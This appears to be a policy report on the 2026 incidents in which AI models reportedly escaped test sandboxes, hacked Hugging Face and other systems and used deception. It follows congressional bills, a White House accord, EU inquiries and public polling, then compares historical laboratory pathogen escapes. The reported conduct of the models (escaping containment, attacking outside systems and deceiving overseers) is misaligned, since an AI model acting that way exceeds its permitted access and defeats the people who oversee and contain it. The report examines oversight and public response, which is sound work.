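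Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out that the posted draft of the bill is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had told anyone about the attack. The Next Web, however, presented the bill as a response to the attack and wrote that the timing was "not a coincidence". The sponsors evidently had a proposal ready and the attack drew attention to it, which is very close to the "little push" that Kingdon described. The speed of Congress's reaction is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than it seems.

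A second group of six House members from both parties proposed a bill days after OpenAI's admission. According to a news report republished by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to independent security audits. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security.

Each further disclosure became an argument for the bills. On 6 August, after Anthropic and Meta reported their own incidents, Lieu told CNBC that Congress needed to get his bill "across the finish line this year", in an interview republished by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026). Both bills were still proposals then.

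### The White House accord

The Trump administration preferred voluntary arrangements. It was already drafting a framework for vetting frontier models before release, and on 4 August it invited companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to review the draft. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the finished framework. Only companies that chose to take part would know the rules, and critics cited in the article worried that Washington was quietly deciding who would get a head start.

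On 29 September, President Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed what he called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia also signed. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies undertook to put "robust internal controls" in place, bring in an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it. He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

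The accord and the six lawmakers' bill both rely on outside auditors. The bill would have a government department accredit the auditors and would legally require developers to cooperate with them, while a company that ignored its auditor under the accord would face only embarrassment. The accord's signatories said that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Amodei said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

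The escapes were one of several reasons for the meeting. Rugaber and colleagues describe it as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, and they mention the bipartisan local opposition to data centres. Still, the date was unfortunate for OpenAI. On the day it promised better internal controls, it also apologised to Australia, and the Times reported on employees it had ignored. Brockman signed for the company. According to its employees, he was one of two executives who made most of the everyday security decisions.

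### Investigations under existing law

Officials with existing legal powers could act without waiting for Congress. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, under a timetable set long before the escapes.

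The Commission used that power in the autumn. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported on 14 October that the EU's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which can end in fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson would say only that officials were still assessing the replies.

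It is uncertain whether the AI Act covers the escapes. The Act exempts research, and both companies' models escaped during tests, so legal experts doubted that the Commission had authority over the incidents, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission also wanted to know whether the models had reached any organisation based in the EU. Its decision on whether to open proceedings could slip to January 2027.

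## What the public knew and thought after the 2026 escapes

By the end of August 2026, House members had proposed two bills on AI safety, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and much of the industry was arguing about open-weight models. The little evidence available suggests that all of this happened without most Americans hearing about the escapes.

Pollsters can measure the public's response to such an event in three ways. They can ask whether people have heard of it (awareness), how dangerous they think AI is (worry), and whether they put AI among the country's most important problems (priority). Priority comes closest to salience. The same person can score very differently on each measure.

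### Awareness

No national pollster seems to have published a question on whether people had heard of the escapes. The best substitute is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which summarises focus groups run by Engagious, an American message-testing company. Participants turned a dial while listening to a script, showing how they felt about each part. Engagious held separate sessions for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and the second on 13 and 20 August.

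Most participants had not heard of the attack before their session, and many were horrified when they learned of it. By the second round, the story had been public for at least three weeks and had reached a Sunday politics programme. If the focus groups are representative, the escapes did not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because Congress had draft laws while most voters did not know about the escapes.

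Awareness may have grown after the groups met. OpenAI later published its technical report and admitted posting users' images online, and The New York Times reported on the staff warnings. Any of these could have reached people who missed the story in July.

Most American voters were hearing about AI in general. In a poll of 1,033 registered voters on 19–22 June, the consultancy Narrative Strategies (2026) found that 48 per cent had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI and another 36 per cent "some". By comparison, 36 per cent had heard a lot about health care costs. With so much AI news, people could easily miss one more story, especially one about a company that few of them had heard of.

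Other AI scandals seem to have reached more people. Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026) described an incident to respondents and asked how they felt about it. The largest group of answers, 34 per cent, expressed outrage and disgust, and many people blamed Elon Musk personally. Only 13 per cent said they hadn't heard of it, though the true share was probably higher because the figure counts only people who volunteered this. The method was also quite unlike a focus group. Still, the result suggests that a scandal spreads further when the culprit is famous. OpenAI is well known, but it gave its admission a bland title, and the victim was a platform for software developers.

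### The story as an argument

Engagious wanted to find out which messages make people support rules for AI. In July its script covered current problems such as jobs and data centres, then future catastrophes, and then six policies:

- the Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks;
- labs must report incidents of concern;
- companies must have a "kill switch" for use in a crisis;
- the United States tightens export controls on AI chips;
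- states may pass safety laws if Congress does nothing;
- citizens get more say over data centres.

Participants supported all six whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The script was much less successful at making catastrophe seem plausible. It used warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, on the theory that people who run AI companies should know. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

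For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, in which a model escaped its "sandbox", hacked others and used deception. The company reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering, and they began comparing the event to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Conservatives became grudgingly willing to accept regulation, though they preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators".

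This supports the idea that an incident can persuade people who ignore expert warnings, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which few users believed of themselves, with the more popular claim that AI is dehumanising. It also admitted that the risks sounded like Hollywood, which could by itself have made listeners less suspicious and prompted some of the film references. The summary omits group sizes and dial scores, and recruiting by ideology left out moderates. Engagious wrote its account of the attack to show why it was worrying, so readers of a neutral news report or a lab's own statement might react much less strongly.

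The dial tests also measured reactions to a full explanation that a company had designed to be easy to follow. People rarely get such an explanation outside a focus group, and most who heard about the escapes would have done so through a headline.

### Worry

National polls after the escapes found high levels of worry about AI. It is hard to tell whether the escapes added to it, because pollsters use different wording and samples. Only questions repeated by the same pollster can show change, and few of those were well timed to compare opinion before and after July 2026.

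YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,559 adult citizens for *The Economist* on 25–27 July, days after OpenAI's admission. Sixty-three per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, and 73 per cent did not trust it to make ethical decisions. In May, 71 per cent had thought the pace too fast, according to YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026). Taken at face value, concern about the pace fell by eight points between May and the week the escapes became news.

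The share who said too fast probably didn't fall. The May answers add up to 100 per cent and the July answers to only 89, so about one person in ten gave no view in July, while the May figures don't include such people. Of those who chose an answer in July, 71 per cent said too fast, the same as in May. This correction is rough, since people who are unsure might lean one way if pressed, but it suggests that the first week of coverage changed opinion little.

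Quinnipiac University in Connecticut has the clearest comparison. Its polls asked in April 2025, March 2026 and September 2026 whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The September results are in Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the earlier ones are in Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Rutgers University in New Jersey asked about emotions, and its report *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) compares late 2024 with August 2026.

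| Pollster and answer | Before the escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| YouGov: AI is advancing too quickly | 71% in May 2026 | 63% in July 2026, or 71% of those who chose an answer |
| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19% in late 2024 | 30% in August 2026 |

Quinnipiac's figures rose by 11 points in the year before the escapes and hardly moved in the six months that included them. Anger rose between Rutgers's two surveys, and a scandal depends more on anger than on worry. However, those surveys were more than a year and a half apart, so the increase could have come well before July.

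YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a September poll, gives the opposite impression. Both pollsters may be right, because they asked about different things. Quinnipiac asked about daily life, which an AI model breaking into a software platform hardly affects. YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are, and an escape is much more relevant to that. The escapes could plausibly have changed opinion about the risks of AI but not about its everyday effects, though other news from the same months could have done the same.

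Answers in September also differed by party. Among Democrats, 53 per cent considered the risks "very serious", against 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans. The parties were closer on the speed of development, and in July 56 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. A politician of either party could therefore criticise a careless lab without offending many supporters.

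In a Quinnipiac poll released on 30 September, 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording makes agreement easy, since people can be somewhat concerned about almost anything that could potentially happen. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are a better measure of strong feeling, and that is still a large share for a danger that once worried only a few specialists. Quinnipiac referred to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" when introducing the result, but the poll can't show how many respondents had those warnings in mind.

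CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and want to slow development down but not stop it. Quinnipiac found a similar preference, with 47 per cent choosing to slow down and 30 per cent wanting companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast. That is within a point of YouGov's July figure, but the two polls used different samples and wording, so they don't show that opinion stayed the same between them.

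Support for rules was higher than any measure of fear. Eighty-six per cent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows them down, and 9 per cent disagreed. The Engagious participants likewise backed the six policies without believing in catastrophe. People apparently already think AI companies need rules, so an incident would have to make them care enough to punish politicians who fail to pass any.

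### Jobs, data centres, war and warnings

Several other things happened in 2026 that could have made people more worried about AI, with or without the escapes.

Worry about jobs is the oldest and most widespread of these concerns. In a poll on 13–15 May, CBS News (2026) found that 65 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 18 per cent expected it to increase them. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent expected losses over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. The share rose more among people aged 18 to 29, from 62 to 75 per cent. In August, the Pew Research Center report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) found that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and it linked young adults' growing concern to work. People who fear for their careers already have a reason to dislike AI,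 and a security failure could not add much to it.

Public opinion of AI had also become more negative before the escapes. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported a Gallup and Bentley University poll in which the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year, after two years of improving attitudes. The article came out on 29 July, so the interviews almost certainly took place before OpenAI's admission.

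Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, turned a general unease into a local political issue. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* linked the opposition to electricity bills, the cost of living, and fears about jobs and the loss of human agency. By 27 August, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) described the opposition as "snowballing". Unlike an escaped model, a planned data centre has a site people can see, and they can attend a meeting about it and vote against it.

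The war in Iran had a different effect, because it competed with AI for space in the news and for people's attention. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported a spring poll in which 14 per cent of voters named Iran as the most important political issue and another 15 per cent named foreign policy, together more than the 24 per cent who chose the economy. The war was still going on when the escapes became news, and in September The Economist/YouGov (2026) still asked respondents how long it would last.

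The influence of warnings from scientists and executives is the hardest to separate from that of the escapes. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought AI executives' public statements about job losses and other risks had reinforced people's anxieties (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Such statements don't seem to work on everybody, since the conservatives in the July Engagious sessions were unmoved by them. After July, the people issuing warnings could also point to the escapes. Someone who became worried after hearing a scientist on television in September might have been reacting to the scientist, to the escape the scientist described, or to both.

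### Priority

In the months before the escapes, almost no voters ranked AI first among the issues facing the country. Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) reports that 1 per cent of 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts, surveyed on 5–14 May, chose AI as the top priority for Congress. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1 per cent of voters picked AI from a list of 16 issues as the country's biggest and another 3 per cent as the second biggest, compared with 29 and 17 per cent for the cost of living.

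After the election on 3 November, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters what had driven their vote. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in an online discussion reported by Mills that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent". The three polls came from different firms and asked different questions, so they don't form a trend. But a result that low in November is hard to reconcile with a large shift in priorities over the summer. The share of people who put AI first stayed far below the 20 per cent imagined in AI 2027, though the real escapes were less frightening than the fictional one.

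Voters' priorities can change quickly, so inertia alone doesn't explain the lack of movement. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that the share naming threats to democracy as the top issue rose from 18 to 28 per cent between June and 19–20 July, while the share naming the economy fell from 38 to 27. Immigration and health care came next. A large enough shock can therefore raise an issue by ten points within a month, but the escapes evidently weren't large enough to do so.

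Questions that force people to choose one issue understate how much AI mattered to the election. A voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may still choose "cost of living". CBS News took a different approach in its exit polls, reported in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one in their own community, including most Republicans, who mainly voted Republican anyway. The economy was also the leading concern in NBC's exit polls, according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026).

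Buchanan's firm also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after the election. Respondents placed AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, though only 1 per cent of voters had given AI as a reason for their vote.

Opponents of data centres also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, by Mills's account. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Just before the election, the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters, found that 52 per cent thought new data centres were bad for the country and 26 per cent thought they were good. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (*TIME*, 2026) credited the issue with helping to shape key races as the Democrats won control of Congress, while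 well-funded groups that favour faster AI development had little to show for their spending.

Campaign advertising gives some idea of what politicians thought would win votes. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, counted 136 races for federal office and state governor in which advertisements called for holding those companies to account. By some estimates the advertisements cost $60 million. From 2020 to 2024 the group had found only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Some candidates did warn of AI's dangers, but the group lists this among the newer and less common messages. The group has an interest in presenting its cause as a vote-winner, but it fairly points out that campaigns test messages before paying to broadcast them,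 so more candidates would probably have used the escapes if they had tested well.

Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the same discussion that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing". He said they felt that the world was speeding up and slipping out of their control. A model breaking out of its test environment would illustrate that feeling well, but few candidates seem to have used the example, and Mamo didn't mention it in his account.

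### What people might make of a stolen model

None of the questions above concerns stolen weights or a foreign government obtaining an American model, but some of the answers are relevant to how people would respond to either.

Two months after OpenAI's admission, when the news had been full of agents, Quinnipiac asked people whether they worried more about humans using AI to do harm or autonomous AI agents doing harm. Fifty-two per cent chose the humans and 33 per cent the agents. A stolen model fits the more common fear, since somebody has taken it in order to use it. People would probably find a theft easier to understand than an escape, and could imagine the consequences without drawing on science fiction.

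Public distrust would make it harder for a lab to present itself as the victim, and people would be quick to believe an employee who contradicted it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3 per cent had a lot. The distrust may not apply to every lab equally. Slingshot told its respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and supporters of both parties praised the company. But the question described the refusal in flattering terms, and such praise may not last if people learn that a company guarded its most valuable file badly.

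Reactions to a theft by China might differ by ideology. Engagious found that conservatives were more concerned than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting control of AI chips and using them against the United States. Conservatives were also the group that executives' warnings had not persuaded, so a Chinese theft might worry people who are not worried by talk of runaway AI. But some conservative men also feared that American rules would leave China unrestrained, and a theft would give them a stronger reason to think so. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A theft could make an agreement seem more urgent to them, or convince them that China would never keep to one.

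## Escapes of pathogens from laboratories

Most Americans seem to have missed the AI escapes of 2026, which injured nobody. Laboratories that handle dangerous germs have a much longer history of failures. Some had thousands of victims and others had none, so they can help show whether casualties determine how much attention a failure gets. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported escapes between 1901 and 2024, few of which are well known today. Fifty-six of them infected people in the community, and 29 killed somebody.

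The table covers seven of the best-known episodes. No common measure of news coverage exists for them, so the fourth column is a rough judgement based on the dates of inquiries, broadcasts and official decisions.

| What escaped | Toll | When the public learned | How long attention lasted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, probably from China or the Soviet Union, 1977 | A worldwide epidemic; estimates of deaths vary widely | Scientists suspected a stored virus from 1978 | Specialists still argue about it | No inquiry and no finding of blame |
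| Smallpox, Birmingham, 1978 | One death, one other case | Within days | About two years | Several laboratories gave up the virus |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, 1979 | 66 deaths by the Soviet count | Rumours in 1979, confirmation in 1992 | Thirteen years, mostly abroad | Russia admitted the accident |
| SARS, Singapore, Taipei and Beijing, 2003–04 | 13 infections, one death | Mostly within days or weeks | A few months | Criticism from the World Health Organization |
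| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, 2007 | No people; 1,578 animals culled | Within days | Several months | New arrangements for inspecting laboratories |
| Anthrax, H5N1 flu and old smallpox vials, United States, 2014 | Nobody fell ill | Within weeks | Months in the news, years in science policy | A pause in funding for some virus research |
| *Brucella* bacteria, Lanzhou, 2019 | 10,528 positive tests, no reported deaths | December 2019, with a full count a year later | About a year, with little notice abroad | The factory lost its licence; residents got compensation |

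The toll does not reliably predict the entries in the last two columns. Lanzhou had thousands of times as many known infections as Birmingham.

### Smallpox in Birmingham

On 24 August 1978, doctors diagnosed smallpox in Janet Parker, a 40-year-old medical photographer at the University of Birmingham who worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered. The last natural infection had been in Somalia ten months earlier, and the World Health Organization was about to certify smallpox eradicated. According to Time's *Smallpox reappears in Britain*, a colleague of Parker's had flown to North Dakota on holiday before the diagnosis, so the alert spread to the United States.

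Within a week, the government asked the microbiologist R. A. Shooter to lead an inquiry. His *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (1980) records "considerable national and international disquiet". Four of the inquiry's six members also sat on the official advisory group that had recommended approving the laboratory, which was not ideal. However, observers from the WHO, the safety regulator and the Trades Union Congress participated fully.

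Earlier smallpox escapes had done more harm. Two people died in London in 1973 after an infection in another laboratory, which led to a public inquiry and new safety recommendations. In 1966 an outbreak in the West Midlands infected 73 people, the first thought to be a photographer in the same Birmingham department. Smallpox was still common in several countries then, so a British outbreak was less remarkable than in 1978, when a single case threatened the eradication of the disease.

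Trade unions helped to keep the outbreak in the news. In late September an official of the Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs (ASTMS) told workers not to return to the university, according to the archive record of LBC/IRN's radio interview *Staff advice after smallpox outbreak* (1978). Shooter delivered the report in December, but lawyers advised the minister not to publish it because the Health and Safety Executive was about to prosecute the university. Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, shows that the minister still sent copies to the unions concerned. By mid-January there had been a leak to the press, and the ASTMS leader, Clive Jenkins, was calling in LBC/IRN's *Smallpox outbreak* (1979) for a public inquiry into laboratory safety.

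Magistrates dismissed the case against the university, and the government published Shooter's report in July 1980. The month before, an MP had referred to the university's "admission of liability", according to Hansard (1980), while the university maintained that the court had cleared it of any fault. Nobody has explained how the virus reached Parker, but it had evidently come from the laboratory, and that was enough for the public to hold the laboratory responsible.

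The scandal also affected laboratories abroad. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the WHO's history of the disease, says the press coverage and the suicide of Henry Bedson, who ran the Birmingham laboratory, had "a dramatic effect" on European laboratory directors. Five of the eight European laboratories that still held the virus had disposed of it by the end of 1979, and by the end of 1983 only two laboratories in the world had any. However, the same chapter shows that most of the reduction came earlier. The number of laboratories holding the virus fell from about 75 in 1975 to 17 or 18 by July 1977, because the WHO had asked them to destroy it or hand it over. The Birmingham scandal sped up a reduction the WHO already wanted, and the remaining laboratories had little reason to refuse because the disease was gone.

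### The SARS escapes

SARS, a coronavirus disease, spread to many countries in 2003. Within a year of the epidemic's end, the virus had infected people in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. Dhawan and colleagues count six separate escapes, four of them from the same institute in Beijing.

In Singapore, a graduate student caught SARS in August 2003 from samples of another virus that the laboratory had accidentally contaminated with SARS. Officials put 25 contacts in home quarantine, and nobody else fell ill. In December a military scientist in Taipei caught SARS after hurriedly cleaning up a leaking waste bag before a trip to a conference in Singapore. He made the trip but infected nobody else. The escapes in Beijing did more harm. A student who did not work with SARS became infected in March 2004, travelled home by train and passed the virus to her mother, who died, and to a nurse,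 who infected five more people. Officials quarantined 747 people.

Investigators found poor record-keeping in Singapore and Taipei, and the WHO criticised the Beijing institute's safety. The first joint report by the WHO and China did not mention two students who had fallen ill in February and been in hospital. Their infections did not appear in a WHO report until that October. This looks like the start of a cover-up effect, but it had few consequences. Dhawan and colleagues note that official and historical reviews of SARS omit the escapes.

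The escapes caused no lasting scandal, even though SARS had frightened the world only a year before and one of the escapes killed someone. One reason may be that the quarantines worked. The outbreak was over within weeks, and no organised group had a demand that would have kept it in the news.

### Sverdlovsk and Lanzhou

In April 1979, workers at a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machines ran for several hours and blew anthrax spores over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. The Soviet account lists 96 cases and 66 deaths. Witnesses put the deaths at about 105, and the true figure may never be known because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

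Officials blamed contaminated meat. They altered the records of early cases, sent false death reports to victims' families and denied that anyone had breathed in the spores, according to Dhawan and colleagues. In June 1980 they told residents that the meat had come from illegal market stalls, and authorities culled more than 100 stray dogs and other animals. A Russian-language magazine had already reported in November 1979 that an explosion at the military site had released deadly bacteria. Western agencies took up the story and alleged a breach of the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons.

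The accident did get attention, but mostly from foreign governments whose main interest was Soviet weapons. They could not inspect the site or question the doctors, because Moscow refused to let in independent scientists. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident in 1992. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, so the admission came too late to hurt its leaders. A cover-up makes a scandal worse only if someone exposes it while the people responsible can still face consequences.

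Forty years later, a *Brucella* vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, which left live bacteria in its waste gas. In July and August 2019, the wind carried them to a veterinary institute and nearby homes. *Brucella* mainly infects livestock, but in people it can cause a long illness with fever and joint pain. *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis* reports that two students at the institute tested positive on 28 November. Within a month, 181 of its students and staff had antibodies, though only one had symptoms. By the end of November 2020, the city had found 10,528 positive results, and 3,244 people had signed compensation agreements.

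Officials disclosed more about Lanzhou than Soviet officials had about Sverdlovsk. They tested 68,571 people, published the total and revoked the factory's licence. But they never published details of how ill the patients were, which made the harm hard to judge, and Dhawan and colleagues criticise long delays in the government's response. The full count came out in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when a bacterial infection that had killed nobody had little chance of making news abroad. Most of those who tested positive may have felt well.

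Soon after the count came out, in December 2020, 61 of 140 employees at another Chinese vaccine company, in Chongqing, tested positive for *Brucella*. The failures were similar to those in Lanzhou. *Outbreak of occupational Brucella infection caused by live attenuated Brucella vaccine* found that workers had opened containers of live bacteria without protective covers. Unlike in Lanzhou, the infection did not spread to the neighbourhood, which the investigators attributed to quick detection. Officials may have been more alert to such outbreaks after Lanzhou.

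### The influenza strain of 1977

In 1977 an H1N1 influenza virus spread around the world from northern China and the Soviet Union. H1N1 had disappeared from people 20 years earlier, so those born since had no immunity. At the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, 3,280 cadets, or 76 per cent, fell ill in nine days. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared the virus's main surface protein with that of strains from around 1950 and found only four differences among its 566 amino acids. A flu virus that had been infecting people or animals for 27 years would have changed far more. Almost everyone now agrees that the 1977 virus had been stored frozen.

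The argument is about how the virus got out. It may have escaped through an accident in a research laboratory, or through a vaccine trial in which either the weakened virus in a live vaccine was not weak enough or researchers deliberately infected volunteers. A few people have suggested it was a biological weapon, but flu was a poor candidate for one, and Rozo and Gronvall think this unlikely.

They favor the vaccine trial explanation. The virus appeared almost simultaneously in three places in China, which a single laboratory accident would not easily explain. Both China and the Soviet Union were testing live flu vaccines, and many samples of the 1977 virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, a typical sign of laboratory weakening. A prominent Chinese virologist, C. M. Chu, also told an American colleague that the virus came from trials on several thousand military recruits, though this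 testimony is second-hand and undocumented. The timing also fits, since an H1N1 outbreak at an American army base in 1976 had prompted a rush to make vaccines. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* describes a WHO meeting in April 1976 that warned against live H1N1 vaccines because they might spread.

*The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* (2024) gives a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial as the most likely source of the 1977 flu pandemic, while Dhawan and colleagues favour a release from laboratory work, which could include work on vaccines. The death toll is also uncertain. Pielke puts it at about 700,000 worldwide in *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate*, but Rozo and Gronvall cite a death rate below 5 per 100,000 people, less than in an ordinary flu season. At that rate, the world total would be about 200,000 at most.

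Political interests have affected the debate from the beginning. The WHO ruled out a laboratory accident in 1978 after Soviet and Chinese laboratories told it that they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time. Western scientists avoided the subject to protect cooperation during the Cold War. Decades later, opponents of risky virus research revived the laboratory theory because it was the best available example of an accident that had caused a global epidemic. Rozo and Gronvall point out that the case would be much less useful to them if the virus came from a vaccine trial. Pielke adds that a laboratory accident would embarrass researchers, while a failed trial would embarrass governments.

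Hundreds of thousands of deaths thus caused no scandal, because nobody established a culprit while the public was paying attention. The same happened in 1995, when an epidemic of Venezuelan equine encephalitis, a disease that mosquitoes spread among horses and people, infected at least 100,000 people in Venezuela and Colombia and killed about 300. The virus matched a strain that a local laboratory was using to make diagnostic tests, but researchers did not discuss a possible escape until years later, and some of them have since had doubts about it.

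### Foot-and-mouth disease from Pirbright

On 3 August 2007, Britain reported foot-and-mouth disease on a cattle farm in Surrey. The disease rarely affects people, but it spreads quickly among livestock, and an epidemic in 2001 had cost the country around $16 billion. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere. The nearby Pirbright site, which housed a government-funded institute and the vaccine manufacturer Merial, was the only place in Britain authorised to keep the virus.

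Investigators found a damaged pipe that carried waste from Merial's plant to the institute's treatment works. Virus had leaked into the ground, and floodwater and the tyres of construction vehicles probably carried contaminated mud to the farms. People at the site had known about the damaged drains for a long time. The institute and the company blamed each other, and Dhawan and colleagues say the exact source is still uncertain.

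The outbreak infected 278 animals, led to the culling of 1,578 and cost an estimated £200 million. Farmers had suffered losses, and their representatives could complain on their behalf. The story returned to the news in September, when the virus reappeared after officials had lifted restrictions on moving livestock. Official reviews followed, and the Health and Safety Executive took over inspecting laboratories that handle dangerous animal diseases.

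News of the outbreak among cattle in Surrey came out quickly partly because the rules required it. Under the animal health code, a country must report an outbreak within 24 hours of confirming it, and a government that delays risks trade bans and fines. The WHO's rules for human disease allow 48 hours and carry no tangible penalties. The safeguards against official silence were therefore stronger for the cattle outbreak than they are for human disease in most countries, and much stronger than they would be for a theft of model weights.

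### The American lapses of 2014

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, announced that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax. One of its laboratories had sent colleagues samples it wrongly believed were dead. In July, workers found decades-old vials of smallpox virus in a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The CDC then disclosed that it had contaminated a mild flu sample with the deadly H5N1 bird flu before sending it to another government laboratory.

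Nobody fell ill, but members of Congress questioned the CDC's director at a hearing that month, and in October the government paused new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS. The three lapses involved staff mishandling or mislaying existing germs, not gain-of-function research, which deliberately alters viruses.

The research was a target because scientists had been arguing over it for more than two years. In 2011, two laboratories altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The virus had killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that the virus needed only a few changes, so critics feared that someone with basic laboratory skills could copy the method. The American government's biosecurity advisers asked the researchers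 to delay publication. In early 2012 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day halt, but it lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. Imperiale and Casadevall (2014), in *Gain of Function Deliberative Process Written Public Comments*, were still describing "a raging controversy" in November 2014.

The lapses gave the critics concrete examples to cite. *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen* (2014), which had a co-author from an arms control organisation, appeared on 11 August, within weeks of the hearing. Rozo and Gronvall attribute the funding pause to the combination of the CDC accidents and the existing controversy. Without the controversy, the accidents would probably have led to better training and new locks at the CDC rather than a funding pause.

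The pause was a limited success. It covered only federally funded research, and the government soon exempted some coronavirus work. In 2016 an advisory board was still preparing its recommendations (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2016, *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate*). The government ended the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of individual projects. Still, the lapses prompted a stronger policy response than the COVID-19 pandemic had by 2022, when Soares cited the failure to ban gain-of-function research as a reason for pessimism about AI.

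### What the lasting cases have in common

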